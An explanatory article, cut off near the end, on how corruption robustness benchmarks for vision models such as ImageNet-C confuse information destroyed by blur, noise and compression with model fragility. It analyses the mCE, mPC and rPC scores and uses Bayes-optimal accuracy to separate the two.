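# Separating information loss from model fragility in corruption robustness metrics

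## What two causes does a lower score on corrupted images mix together?

Corruption robustness is the ability of a computer vision model to keep giving correct answers as its input images get worse. Sensors add noise in low light, a moving subject or a badly focused lens causes blur, compression discards detail, and fog or snow hides part of the scene. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) calls these effects common corruptions and distinguishes them from adversarial noise, the barely visible changes that an attacker computes to fool a model.

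Researchers usually measure corruption robustness by damaging the images of an existing test set in a controlled way and recording how far a model's score falls. Some of the fall may come from a weakness of the model, which fails on images that still contain enough information to answer, and some may come from the corruption removing that information. Heavy enough blur, for example, removes what any observer, human or machine, would need to answer, so the resulting errors don't reflect a weakness of the model. The reported score combines the two effects and doesn't show how much each contributed.

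### How a corruption benchmark is made

Most corruption benchmarks follow the pattern of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started with the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. They then applied 15 types of corruption from four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, so every photograph yields 75 corrupted copies. Where possible, the effect also varies between images; for example, each photograph gets its own fog cloud.

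The researcher first measures the model's error on the original photographs, which gives the clean score. The same model then classifies the corrupted copies, and the researcher checks each answer against the label of the original. Hendrycks and Dietterich rule out training on the ImageNet-C images and discourage training on the same corruption types, because they want to measure how well a model performs on corruptions absent from its training data. The researcher then averages the 75 results over corruption types and severities to get one or two headline numbers.

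Each corrupted image is an altered copy of a clean one, so a difference in score between them must come from the corruption. New photographs taken in bad weather would differ from the clean set in many other ways, such as location and subject. Using altered copies also saves labeling work, because they keep the labels of the clean images.

ImageNet-C tests classification, in which a model picks one label for the whole image from a fixed list. Researchers have applied the same method to other tasks. In object detection, the model draws a box around each object of certain kinds and names it. In segmentation, it assigns a class such as road, car or sky to every pixel. In visual question answering, it answers a written question about an image, either by writing a response or by choosing one from a list. Most systems that do this are vision-language models, which take images and text as input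 and answer in text.

The procedure is nearly the same for visual question answering. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, describe a test item as an image, a question, a set of answer options and the position of the correct option. They corrupt only the image. With 19 corruption types at five severities, their 849 questions become 80,655 corrupted items. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, use 133 corruption settings and also keep the question and the correct answer fixed.

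### The inherited label

All of these benchmarks give the corrupted image the label of the clean one, which assumes that the correct answer is still recoverable after the corruption. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) includes this assumption in its definition of common corruptions as changes to the appearance of images "without changing their semantic content". In *LAION-C*, a benchmark of six highly artificial distortions, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) express the assumption in terms of probability, saying that the distribution of the images changes while the probability of each label given the image stays the same.

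The label "frog" stays correct for a photograph of a frog however much noise is added, because the label describes the scene in front of the camera. But scoring a model on the noisy image is fair only if the pixels still show that the animal is a frog.

Benchmark designers know that their strongest settings are harsh. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that ImageNet-C corruptions can range "from negligible to pulverizing". Li and colleagues set the top intensity of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing. *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) describes the highest of its five severities as a significant challenge even for human vision. Harsh settings are useful because a benchmark that current models can already solve can't show how much later ones improve. But the hardest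 part of the test is then also where the inherited labels are most doubtful.

Wan and Wang (2026) still follow this convention in *M3-Test*, which corrupts both the images and the wording of 1,500 visual questions. Two annotators checked a sample of 300 edited questions and found that all of them kept their meaning, but they did not check the corrupted images. Wan and Wang graded answers about blurred, noisy and compressed images against the original reference answers, with blur radii of up to six pixels and JPEG quality as low as 10. They did leave out datasets built around reading text in images, which excludes many of the questions that blur would be most likely to make unanswerable.

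A label inherited from the clean image can also be wrong because the corruption changes the answer. Saxena and colleagues found that inverting an image's colours lowered models' scores by 10.1 percentage points on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Inversion loses no information, since inverting the image again restores the original. But if a question asks for the colour of a car, the label still gives the original colour, and a model that correctly names the colour shown is marked wrong. Blur, noise and compression rarely change the answer. The more common problem with them is that the image no longer shows enough to answer the question.

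### One photograph, two questions

When a street photograph of a bus is heavily blurred, a viewer can still answer "Is there a bus?" because the large red shape on the road remains visible. The viewer can't answer "What number is on the bus?" because the digits have run together into a grey smudge. Both questions concern the same image with the same corruption at the same severity, so whether a corrupted image is answerable depends on the task as well as the image.

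An item is an image paired with a task, such as answering a question, finding an object or labelling a pixel. It is answerable if the correct answer can still be recovered from the corrupted image. Model fragility is the part of the drop in score that comes from errors on answerable items. Information loss is the part that no system could avoid, because the corrupted image no longer determines the answer.

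Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether a bus is present and 100 about the number on a bus. On clean images, a model gets 90 of each right and scores 90%. Heavy blur then makes the numbers unreadable but leaves the buses visible. The model now gets 80 of the first kind right and none of the second, so its score falls 50 points to 40%. The ten additional errors about whether a bus is present account for 5 of those points and are due to fragility. The other 45 points are due to information loss, because nobody could read the numbers. A second model might also fall 50 points on a test where every answer was still visible, and its whole drop would be due to fragility.

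Photographs taken by blind people, who cannot check their own pictures, show that visible damage is only loosely related to whether a question about an image can be answered. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), Chiu, Zhao and Gurari had five crowdworkers examine each of 39,181 such images. The workers marked 41.0% as blurry but only 14.8% as too poor for their content to be recognized. Judging by the study's figures, roughly three in four of the blurry photographs were still recognizable. Chiu and colleagues also tried five automatic measures of image quality, and none could separate the recognizable images from the unrecognizable ones. They conclude that quality has to be defined for a specific task. Recognizing the content is a fairly easy task, and many of the photographers wanted something more exact. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), a study of questions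 that blind people asked about their own photographs, 28.63% of the questions were unanswerable, either because the picture was unsuitable or because it did not show what the person had asked about.

Whether a corruption has removed the information needed to answer a question has to be judged item by item. The evidence does not support a general rule based on type of task, such as that blur destroys questions about text and spares questions about objects. Usama and colleagues applied the same corruptions to one set of questions that require reading text in photographs and to another about objects and their relations. Under the strongest glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass would, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56% on the text questions and from 62.5% to just under 50% on the object questions. This result comes from a single, older model (LLaVA 1.5), and the two sets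 use different photographs. Still, large lettering on a shop front can evidently survive a blur that hides a small object in the background.

A model's difficulty with an image is also a poor guide to whether the corruption destroyed information. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that can both interpret and restore images. In one example, the system receives a picture with severe motion blur and can't read the text on a sign until it runs a restoration step. The restoration had only the blurred pixels and its training to work from, so the information was not necessarily gone when the text was unreadable.

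### Chance accuracy

A model can still guess an item correctly after corruption has removed the information needed to answer it. Chance accuracy is the share of items a system would get right by picking at random from the possible answers. If every option is equally likely to be picked, this is one divided by the number of options, which gives 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-C, 6.25% for the 16 classes of LAION-C, 10% for a question with ten options and 50% for a yes-or-no question. Random guessing almost never succeeds when the model has to write its own answer or place a box around an object.

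These differences affect how far the score appears to fall. If the 100 questions about bus numbers had offered four options each, random guessing would have got about 25 of them right. The score after blur would then have been 52.5% instead of 40%, even though the model could see no more of the image. Information loss therefore lowers a score towards chance, and towards zero only when chance is close to zero.

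When a model performs at chance on corrupted images, the corruption may have removed the information needed for the task, or the model may be failing to use information that is still there. Chance performance alone therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

### Why the difference matters

Training can reduce fragility. To test whether their distortions had made the images impossible to classify, Li and colleagues trained a large vision model on about 336,000 images with the same distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on a distortion that redraws the picture as bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on one that covers the picture with pasted patches. In both cases, more than 40 points of the original shortfall had been fragility, because the images still contained the information needed to classify them. The retrained model still got about a third of the images with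 pasted patches wrong. Those errors could come from lost information or from fragility that this round of training did not remove.

Results on ImageNet-C support a similar argument. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a mean corruption error of 76.7 for ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, on a scale that puts the older network AlexNet at 100. *DINOv3* (2025) lists 19.6 for its largest model. The test images are the same, so most of the errors that disappeared were not due to missing information. Newer models also recognize clean images better, and Li and colleagues point out that training sets collected from the web already contain plenty of blurred and compressed pictures. These differences explain how the errors went away, but the test images still contained enough information to avoid most of those errors.

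Some fragility is visible without retraining. Saxena and colleagues found that the mildest setting of glass blur lowered nine vision-language models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by 1.6. Blur that mild leaves the scene easy to make out, so it is unlikely to have erased the answers to that many questions.

Training cannot recover lost information. If the camera failed to record the digits, a user who needs them must get a better picture by using a better camera, holding it steadier or trying again. A carmaker that confuses information loss with fragility will either pay for retraining that cannot help or replace cameras that were good enough. Chiu and colleagues built their predictors so that a blind photographer could learn at once that a picture is unusable and retake it, instead of waiting nearly two minutes for a remote helper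 to say so.

When no better picture is available, the right response is to abstain. *VB* (2026), a benchmark of what can and cannot be seen in a photograph, warns that guessing on insufficient evidence can be more dangerous than abstaining, for example in driving and medical imaging. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a robot to abstain if the critical evidence is blurred, too small or hidden. Without such a prompt, models do not reliably abstain. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three small models on increasingly blurred images. Between 28.7% and 48.1% of their answers stayed the same from the clean image through to the strongest blur, where even the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. An ordinary corruption benchmark does not discourage this, because it compares each response with the inherited label.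 A justified "I can't tell" therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, and a lucky guess gets full marks.

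## How do the standard scores count an item whose answer has been destroyed?

Most corruption benchmarks report one or more of four scores: mean corruption error (mCE), relative mCE, mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC). All four compare the model's answers with labels inherited from the clean images, so a wrong answer about a bus number that blur has erased counts as an ordinary mistake. Relative mCE and rPC also adjust for the model's clean score, and researchers often read them as measures of robustness alone. But this adjustment does not correct for missing information, and it can make a model that does well on clean images look more fragile than it is.

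### mCE and relative mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed mCE to put corruptions of unequal difficulty on one scale. Fog, for example, often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does. They therefore divide the model's errors under each corruption by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet. Let $E_{c,s}$ be the model's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, let $R_{c,s}$ be the reference model's error rate, and let $N_c$ be the number of corruption types (15 in ImageNet-C). Then

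$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s} R_{c,s}}$$

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so the reference model scores 100. Lower scores are better. Hendrycks and Dietterich add that any model can serve as the reference, even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE is the average error.

A model can get a low mCE just by being accurate on clean images. Relative mCE is meant to isolate the decline from the model's own clean level, so it subtracts the clean error first. Wang and colleagues write the formula with explicit brackets, which make clear that the subtraction applies at every severity:

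$$\text{relative mCE} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s} (E_{c,s}-E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s} (R_{c,s}-R_{\text{clean}})}$$

The two scores can rank models differently. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0, which means it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, though its accuracy drops slightly more from its clean level. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from such results that between AlexNet and ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed".

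### mPC and rPC

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, carried the ImageNet-C method over to detectors and dropped the reference model. Their basic measure is average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the objects, draws its boxes accurately and raises few false alarms. If $P_{c,s}$ is this score under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $N_s$ is the number of severities, then

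$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{s} P_{c,s} \qquad\qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Higher values are better for both mPC and rPC. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and also report rPC, to distinguish gains due to a higher clean score from gains due to coping better with corruption. He, Ding and colleagues (2023) use the same two scores in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*. They warn that a detector with a higher mPC is not necessarily more robust, since its performance may also fall faster, and they treat a higher rPC as the sign of better robustness.

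### One unanswerable question in each score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and one of them asks for the number on a bus. The model reads the number correctly in the clean photograph. Heavy blur then erases the digits, and the model's wrong answer adds 0.1 percentage points to its error rate under that blur.

This extra error raises the numerator of mCE. It also raises the numerator of relative mCE, because the clean error includes no mistake on this question to offset it. mPC falls because the average includes one fewer correct answer. rPC also falls, because the clean score in its denominator still includes the correct answer to the clean version.

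The reference model can't read the digits either, so the denominator of mCE also rises. This doesn't cancel the error, because adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction moves the fraction towards 1. A model that makes fewer errors than the reference therefore gets a worse mCE than it would without the question. (A model that makes more errors than the reference moves towards 1 from the other side and benefits.)

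If the model had already misread the number in the clean photograph, mCE and mPC would still count an error on the blurred one. Relative mCE and rPC would count no new loss, because the model was already wrong before the blur. A model that could never read bus numbers can therefore look more robust on relative mCE and rPC than one that could.

### How unanswerable items shrink a difference in mCE

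Suppose a model gets 30% of answerable items wrong and the reference model gets 50% wrong. The ratio of their error rates is 0.60, so the model makes 40% fewer errors. A corruption then makes 40% of the items unanswerable, and both models fail all of them. The model's error rate becomes 0.6 × 30% + 40% = 58%, the reference model's becomes 0.6 × 50% + 40% = 70%, and the ratio rises to 0.83. The model still gets only 30% of answerable items wrong, but it now appears to make only 17% fewer errors than the reference. The table extends the example to other shares of unanswerable items.

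| Unanswerable items | Model's error | Reference model's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 44% | 60% | 0.73 |
| 40% | 58% | 70% | 0.83 |
| 60% | 72% | 80% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 0.96 |

A reader who sees only the 0.83 can't recover the 0.60. A weaker model would also score 0.83 if it erred on 41.5% of items in a test where every item is answerable and the reference errs on 50%.

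Questions that are too hard for both models have the same effect as unanswerable ones. Saxena and colleagues computed mCE for nine vision-language models on two sets of questions, using the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each set as the reference. On MMBench, where the models answer 85% to 91% of the clean questions correctly, mCE ranges from 62.9 to 100. On MMMU-Pro, whose professional-level questions the models mostly get wrong even on clean images, it ranges from 85.0 to 101.1. Most of the errors in both the numerator and the denominator on MMMU-Pro have nothing to do with corruption, so the narrower range doesn't show that the models are more alike in robustness.

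Dividing by the reference model's errors gives less weight to the hardest corruptions. AlexNet misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with random colours, and 56.5% of images with altered brightness. One more percentage point of error therefore adds about 1.1 points to the corruption error for impulse noise and 1.8 points to that for brightness. But AlexNet's errors are a poor guide to information loss, so this weighting can't be relied on to offset even part of the problem. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, AlexNet misclassifies about 79% of images, while the largest model in *DINOv3* misclassifies roughly 11% to 18%, judging by its mCE.

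### Why the clean score doesn't correct for lost information

Two hypothetical models have no fragility and differ only in their clean error, which is 23.9% for the first, as for ResNet-50, and 43.5% for the second, as for AlexNet. A corruption destroys 40% of the items at random and leaves the rest untouched. Each model loses 40% of its correct answers, which is 30.4 percentage points for the first and 22.6 for the second. With the second model as the reference, the first gets a relative corruption error of 135, which would normally mean that it is much less robust. Here the score is above 100 only because the first model had more correct answers to lose, and it is 135 whatever share of the items the corruption destroys.

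On ImageNet-C, this bias is too small to explain why ResNet-50 seemed no more robust than AlexNet. The published error rates imply that ResNet-50 loses about 37 points on average and AlexNet about 35, a ratio of 1.05. If every error DINOv3 still makes is unavoidable, and the unanswerable images are spread evenly over those the two older networks had got right and wrong, removing these images would lower the ratio to between 0.93 and 0.98. The two networks would still have lost similar amounts on the answerable images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich's conclusion holds.

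In the imaginary case, rPC treats the two models equally, because each keeps 60% of its clean score. But a model with no fragility ought to keep 100%. If $u$ is the share of items that the corruption makes unanswerable, and $r$ is the share of its correct answers that the model keeps on the remaining items, then

$$\text{rPC} = (1-u)\,r$$

Dividing by the clean score can't remove the factor $1-u$, because the corruption lowers only the numerator. A model could have an rPC of 50% because it fails on half of the items it used to get right, even though every answer is still visible, or because half the answers have disappeared and it makes no new mistakes on the rest.

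The formula assumes that corruption destroys easy and hard items equally often, which is doubtful in object detection. Small objects are harder to find in clean images and disappear sooner under blur. Suppose a test contains 100 large and 100 small objects, and the score is the share of objects found. On clean images, detector A finds 90 large and 60 small objects, and detector B finds 90 large and 20 small ones. Blur then erases every small object, while each detector still finds its 90 large ones. A keeps 90 of 150 objects, an rPC of 60%, and B keeps 90 of 110, an rPC of 82%. Neither detector is fragile, but B looks far more robust because it missed most of the small objects in the clean images.

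### The first detection benchmarks

Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types, at five severities each, to general photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO and to street scenes from Cityscapes. They trained the widely used detector Faster R-CNN on the clean images of each dataset and tested it on the corrupted ones.

| Dataset | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
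| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

The PASCAL VOC figures use a more lenient measure, which accepts any box that overlaps the true box by at least 50%. COCO and Cityscapes share a stricter measure, and the clean scores on them are almost the same. But the detector keeps half its score on COCO and only a third on Cityscapes, which Michaelis and colleagues note contains many small objects.

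Small objects could produce this result in two ways. The detector may be fragile, relying on fine detail that noise and blur disturb, and so miss a distant pedestrian whom a person would still notice. Or information may have been lost, because the pedestrian covered so few pixels that nothing recognizable is left after corruption. An rPC of 33.4% is compatible with either explanation or any mixture of the two. Separating them would require establishing which objects were still detectable in each corrupted image.

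A similar difficulty arises in *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tests systems that search drone images for missing people. *AegisBench* reports the share of the clean score that a detector loses, which is one minus rPC for a single condition. Its strongest motion blur is 100 pixels long on the large images of one dataset and 16 pixels long on the small images of the other, so that it covers the same fraction of the frame. But most people in both datasets occupy boxes of roughly 32 to 96 pixels on a side. The same severity level therefore smears most people across more than their own length in the first dataset and across half their length or less in the second. For this reason, Vinaykumar and Kamasani do not attribute the difference between the datasets' results to drone height alone.

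Retraining shows that at least part of the loss on Cityscapes was fragility. Michaelis and colleagues made stylized copies of the training images, keeping the content of each photograph but replacing its textures with those of paintings. When they trained Faster R-CNN on the originals and the copies together, its mPC on Cityscapes rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while its clean score stayed at about 36. About 5 points of the original 24.2-point gap between the clean score and mPC were evidently avoidable, but the experiment doesn't show what caused the other 19.

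Even a complete failure can be partly avoidable. In AegisBench, all three detectors missed every person in both datasets at the darkest setting, a relative drop of 100%. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained them further on less severe darkness, the detectors found between 6% and 19% of the people at that setting.

### When mPC and rPC disagree

Michaelis and colleagues also trained one detector on the stylized copies alone. On COCO, the three ways of training gave these results:

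| Training images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Stylized | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| Standard and stylized | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |

The detector trained only on stylized images has the best rPC and the worst mPC. Its average score across all corruptions is the lowest, but its clean score was also much lower than the others', so it had less room to fall. Combined training is the better choice for bad weather, since it gives the highest mPC with a slightly lower score on clean images. The stylized detector's high rPC may mean that it handles disturbed textures better. It may also mean that the objects it already missed on clean images were the ones corruption would have erased anyway.

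rPC can even rise when the number of points lost stays the same. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, loses 18.1 points on COCO. Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest detector in the study, loses 17.9. Its rPC is nevertheless 64.7% instead of 50.2%, because its clean score is 50.6 and the loss is a smaller fraction of it. Comparing Faster R-CNN detectors with different backbones, Michaelis and colleagues describe most corruptions as imposing a fixed penalty that doesn't depend on the clean score. A fixed penalty is what one would expect if the same objects had vanished for every detector. It is also what one would expect if the detectors shared a weakness, which is plausible for networks trained on the same clean photographs.

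### Can the change in the image predict the drop?

If the drop in score depended only on how much the image was damaged, researchers could estimate information loss from the pixels without considering the task. Michaelis and colleagues tested two measures of damage on PASCAL VOC. Pixel error is the typical difference between the original and corrupted pixel values, and structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two images look.

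Pixel error and structural similarity both predicted rPC only weakly. Pixel error had a correlation of 0.45 in the unexpected direction, with detectors keeping more of their score under corruptions that changed the pixels more. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local structure in place, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels and does great harm. Structural similarity had a correlation of 0.48 in the expected direction, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in rPC between corruption types.

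AegisBench contains an even clearer case. At their strongest settings, simulated smoke and dust each reduce image contrast to nearly the same level. On one dataset, the same detector still finds 39.1% of the people through the smoke but only 5.8% through the dust.

None of these comparisons measures information loss directly, because each relies on a detection score that reflects both information loss and model fragility. They do rule out using a single number for image damage as a substitute for the share of unanswerable items. The kind of structure that a corruption disturbs seems to matter more. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) finds that corruptions from robustness benchmarks generally lower detection scores more than distortions from image-quality research do. It suggests this is because the robustness corruptions disrupt the content and structure of a scene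 more aggressively, while the quality distortions may leave objects intact. If so, some of the larger drop could be information loss, although a detector can also fail on disrupted structure that is still recognizable.

### The scores in current research

These scores are all still in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports mCE on four corrupted versions of ImageNet data, and *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies mCE and a relative corruption error to models that match images with text. In detection, *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) presents a rise in mPC from 41.3 to 43.6 on a driving dataset as evidence of improved robustness. A gain like this is easier to interpret than a drop. No method can recover an object that has left no trace in the image, so the additional detections must come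 from images that still contained enough information, although some may reflect better performance on clean images.

Drops in score are harder to interpret. *COD10K-C* (2026) tests systems that outline camouflaged animals and scores how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one. SINet-v2 has the best average score on corrupted images, 0.644, but keeps 87.7% of its clean score, while RobustCODLite scores 0.632 and keeps about 92%. The paper takes the higher percentage as a sign of resilience, and attributes two systems' losses under texture-disrupting corruptions to their reliance on texture. But a slight difference in texture may be all that separates a camouflaged animal from its background, and a corruption that removes this difference could leave nothing to outline.

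In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) apply mPC and rPC beyond images, to models that estimate a quantity such as heart rate from several sensors, one of which has failed. They average errors instead of correct answers, so lower values are better, and they describe a model with a low mPC and a high rPC as "accurate yet fragile". One of their simulated failures adds a constant to a sensor's readings, which preserves every rise and fall in the signal. Another replaces all the readings with a constant, which destroys everything the sensor measured and leaves the model with only the other sensors. Some of the resulting error may be unavoidable, but rPC counts all of it as degradation of the model.

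Some benchmark designers respond to very low scores by capping the severity of the corruptions. *WiSE-OD* (2025), a study of detection in infrared images, recommends going no higher than severity two out of five for one of its two datasets, whose images are already compressed. This probably removes some unanswerable items. But the cap is based partly on how badly the models did, so it can also remove answerable images on which the models are fragile.

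*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) takes the opposite approach. Its main analysis of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors keeps only each model's worst score across all corruption types at a given severity. The worst score is likely to come from a corruption that erases a lot of information, so information loss affects this measure more than it affects an average. The paper nevertheless treats the worst score as a measure of generalization. It concludes that even InternImage, which generalizes best among its segmentation models, lacks true generalization, because a model that had it would show only a minimal drop in performance. That standard is fair only if the corrupted images still contain nearly all the answers.

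## When is an answer gone from the pixels?

A corruption removes an answer completely only if the damaged image is no help in guessing it. Few corruptions go that far. A blurred bus number may look like a 3 or an 8 but clearly not a 1, so a viewer still guesses better with the image than without it. Measuring information loss therefore requires probabilities for the possible answers.

### Best achievable accuracy

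Imagine an ideal classifier that knows how likely each answer is, given the corrupted image. Its best strategy is to choose the most likely answer every time, and it is then right with exactly that answer's probability. Best achievable accuracy is the average of this largest probability over all images of the kind under test. If $z$ is a corrupted image and $y$ a possible answer, then

$$B_{\text{corr}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{y}\, p(y \mid z)\Big]$$

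Statisticians call the ideal classifier the Bayes classifier and its error rate the Bayes error. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) gives this error as the average of one minus the largest class probability.

Suppose three blurred pictures each come with a four-option question. The first is still clear enough to give one option a probability of 100%. In the second, the most likely option has a probability of 70%. The third gives no clue, so each option has a probability of 25%. The best achievable accuracy on the three is 65%, the average of the highest probability for each picture. Training cannot reduce the error rate on pictures like the second below 30%, because even the ideal classifier is wrong that often.

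The average has to cover new images of the same kind, not just the test images. A program that had memorized the test set could match even a badly damaged copy to its original and look up the label, so its accuracy would not measure how much information the damage had removed.

### Splitting a drop in two

Let $A$ be a model's accuracy and $B$ the best achievable accuracy, each on clean and on corrupted images. The model's shortfall is $B - A$. Writing each accuracy as $B$ minus the shortfall and subtracting gives

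$$A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corr}} = \underbrace{(B_{\text{clean}}-B_{\text{corr}})}_{\text{fall in best achievable accuracy}} + \underbrace{\big[(B_{\text{corr}}-A_{\text{corr}})-(B_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{clean}})\big]}_{\text{growth of the shortfall}}$$

If a model drops from 88% to 50% while the best achievable accuracy drops from 98% to 70%, the model has lost 38 points. The ideal classifier lost 28 of them too. The model's shortfall grew from 10 points to 20, which accounts for the other 10. (The best achievable accuracy on clean images can be below 100% because some clean photographs are ambiguous or wrongly labeled.)

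The equation is exact, but a single split for a whole test can hide fragility. In the earlier example, with 100 questions about whether a bus is present and 100 about its number, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 40% and the best achievable accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. The shortfall was 10 points both before and after the blur, so its growth was zero. Yet the model made ten new errors about buses that were still visible. They were offset because the blur also erased ten numbers that the model had misread in the clean photographs, which removed the shortfall on those questions.

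Splitting the accuracy drop separately for each kind of question fixes this. On questions about presence, the best achievable accuracy stays at 100%, so the model's 10-point drop comes entirely from a larger shortfall. On questions about numbers, the best achievable accuracy falls by 100 points and the shortfall shrinks by 10, so the model's accuracy drops by 90 points. Over the whole test, fragility accounts for 5 points of the drop and information loss for 45, as before.

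### Restoration adds no information about the answer

The data processing inequality is a basic result of information theory. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state it for a chain in which an answer $y$ is linked to an image $x$, and some procedure turns $x$ into a processed image $z$ without any other access to the answer. Then

$$I(x, y) \ge I(z, y)$$

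where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer. Turgeman and Tirer also prove a version for accuracy with two classes: the ideal classifier makes at least as many errors on the processed images as on the originals. For any number of classes, the reason is simple. Whatever a classifier can do with the processed image, another classifier can do with the original by carrying out the processing as its first step.

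Corruption is a form of processing, so it can never raise the best achievable accuracy. Sharpening, denoising or enlarging the corrupted image afterwards cannot raise it either, even with a large generative model. Such a model may draw crisp digits on the bus, but they are only a guess based on the smudge and the model's training. A second photograph of the same bus can raise the best achievable accuracy because it adds new information from the scene.

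An invertible change to an image loses no information. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* that such a change leaves the Bayes error the same, because neither the change nor its inverse can lower it. Mirroring a picture is invertible, so if the correct answer stays the same, any resulting drop in score is due entirely to the model's fragility.

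Restoration nevertheless helps real models. Turgeman and Tirer added noise to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, at the same level for training and testing. A denoiser trained on 15,000 separate clean images lowered the error of a standard network that classified the denoised images. The gain was greatest with a moderate number of training examples. A good enough classifier would learn to handle the noise by itself given unlimited examples, but with fewer, the denoiser handles part of the noise for it. When restoration improves a score, the corrupted image must already have contained the information needed for the improvement.

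### What blur, noise and downscaling destroy

Noise lowers the best achievable accuracy gradually. In Turgeman and Tirer's mathematical model, the images of two equally common classes scatter around two average images, with random noise of equal strength in every pixel. The ideal classifier's accuracy then depends only on the ratio of the distance between the two averages to the noise level (its standard deviation). If half that distance is three times the noise level, the ideal classifier is right 99.9% of the time. Doubling the noise lowers this to 93.3%, doubling it again to 77.3%, and once more to 64.6%. Accuracy falls to 50%, the same as a coin toss, only in the limit of infinite noise.

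Theoretical work on robustness describes the same overlap. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives the unavoidable error by spreading the data distribution over the range of possible disturbances, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that the resulting error exceeds the ordinary Bayes error. That proof applies to classifiers that must stay correct for every change within a given range, which is harder than classifying one noisy copy, so the accuracy limits it sets can't be read as the best achievable accuracy on a corruption benchmark.

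Blur without noise destroys much less information than it appears to. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and someone who knows the weights and has the exact result can largely solve for the original. But an ordinary image file rounds the result to whole grey levels from 0 to 255. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels leaves stripes that repeat every 12 pixels with 29% of their contrast, so a difference of 100 grey levels becomes 29. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep only 0.0015%, so the same difference becomes 0.0015 levels, which is far smaller than the rounding error. Undoing the blur would mean amplifying these finer stripes about 66,000 times, along with any noise in the picture.

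Downscaling removes detail. If a program averages each four-by-four block of pixels, one number replaces 16, so many different originals produce the same small image. This makes a question unanswerable only if those originals have different answers. If many street scenes shrink to the same few pixels and all of them contain a bus, "Is there a bus?" is still answerable. If some show route 38 and others route 33, the route number can't be determined from the small image.

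Even when the digits are unreadable, the ideal classifier may do better than chance, because it can use context. Suppose four bus routes serve the street in the photograph, with 12, 2, 1 and 1 buses an hour. A classifier that recognizes the street and knows the timetable can answer with the busiest route and be right 75% of the time. Best achievable accuracy includes these answers, since the formula doesn't distinguish reading a number from inferring it from the surroundings. Calling an item unanswerable therefore requires deciding how uncertain the best guess has to be and whether a guess from context should count.

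### Information that exists and information a model can use

The ideal classifier has unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the probabilities, but real systems have neither. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation would decrypt it. But a reader who can't break the code learns practically nothing from it.

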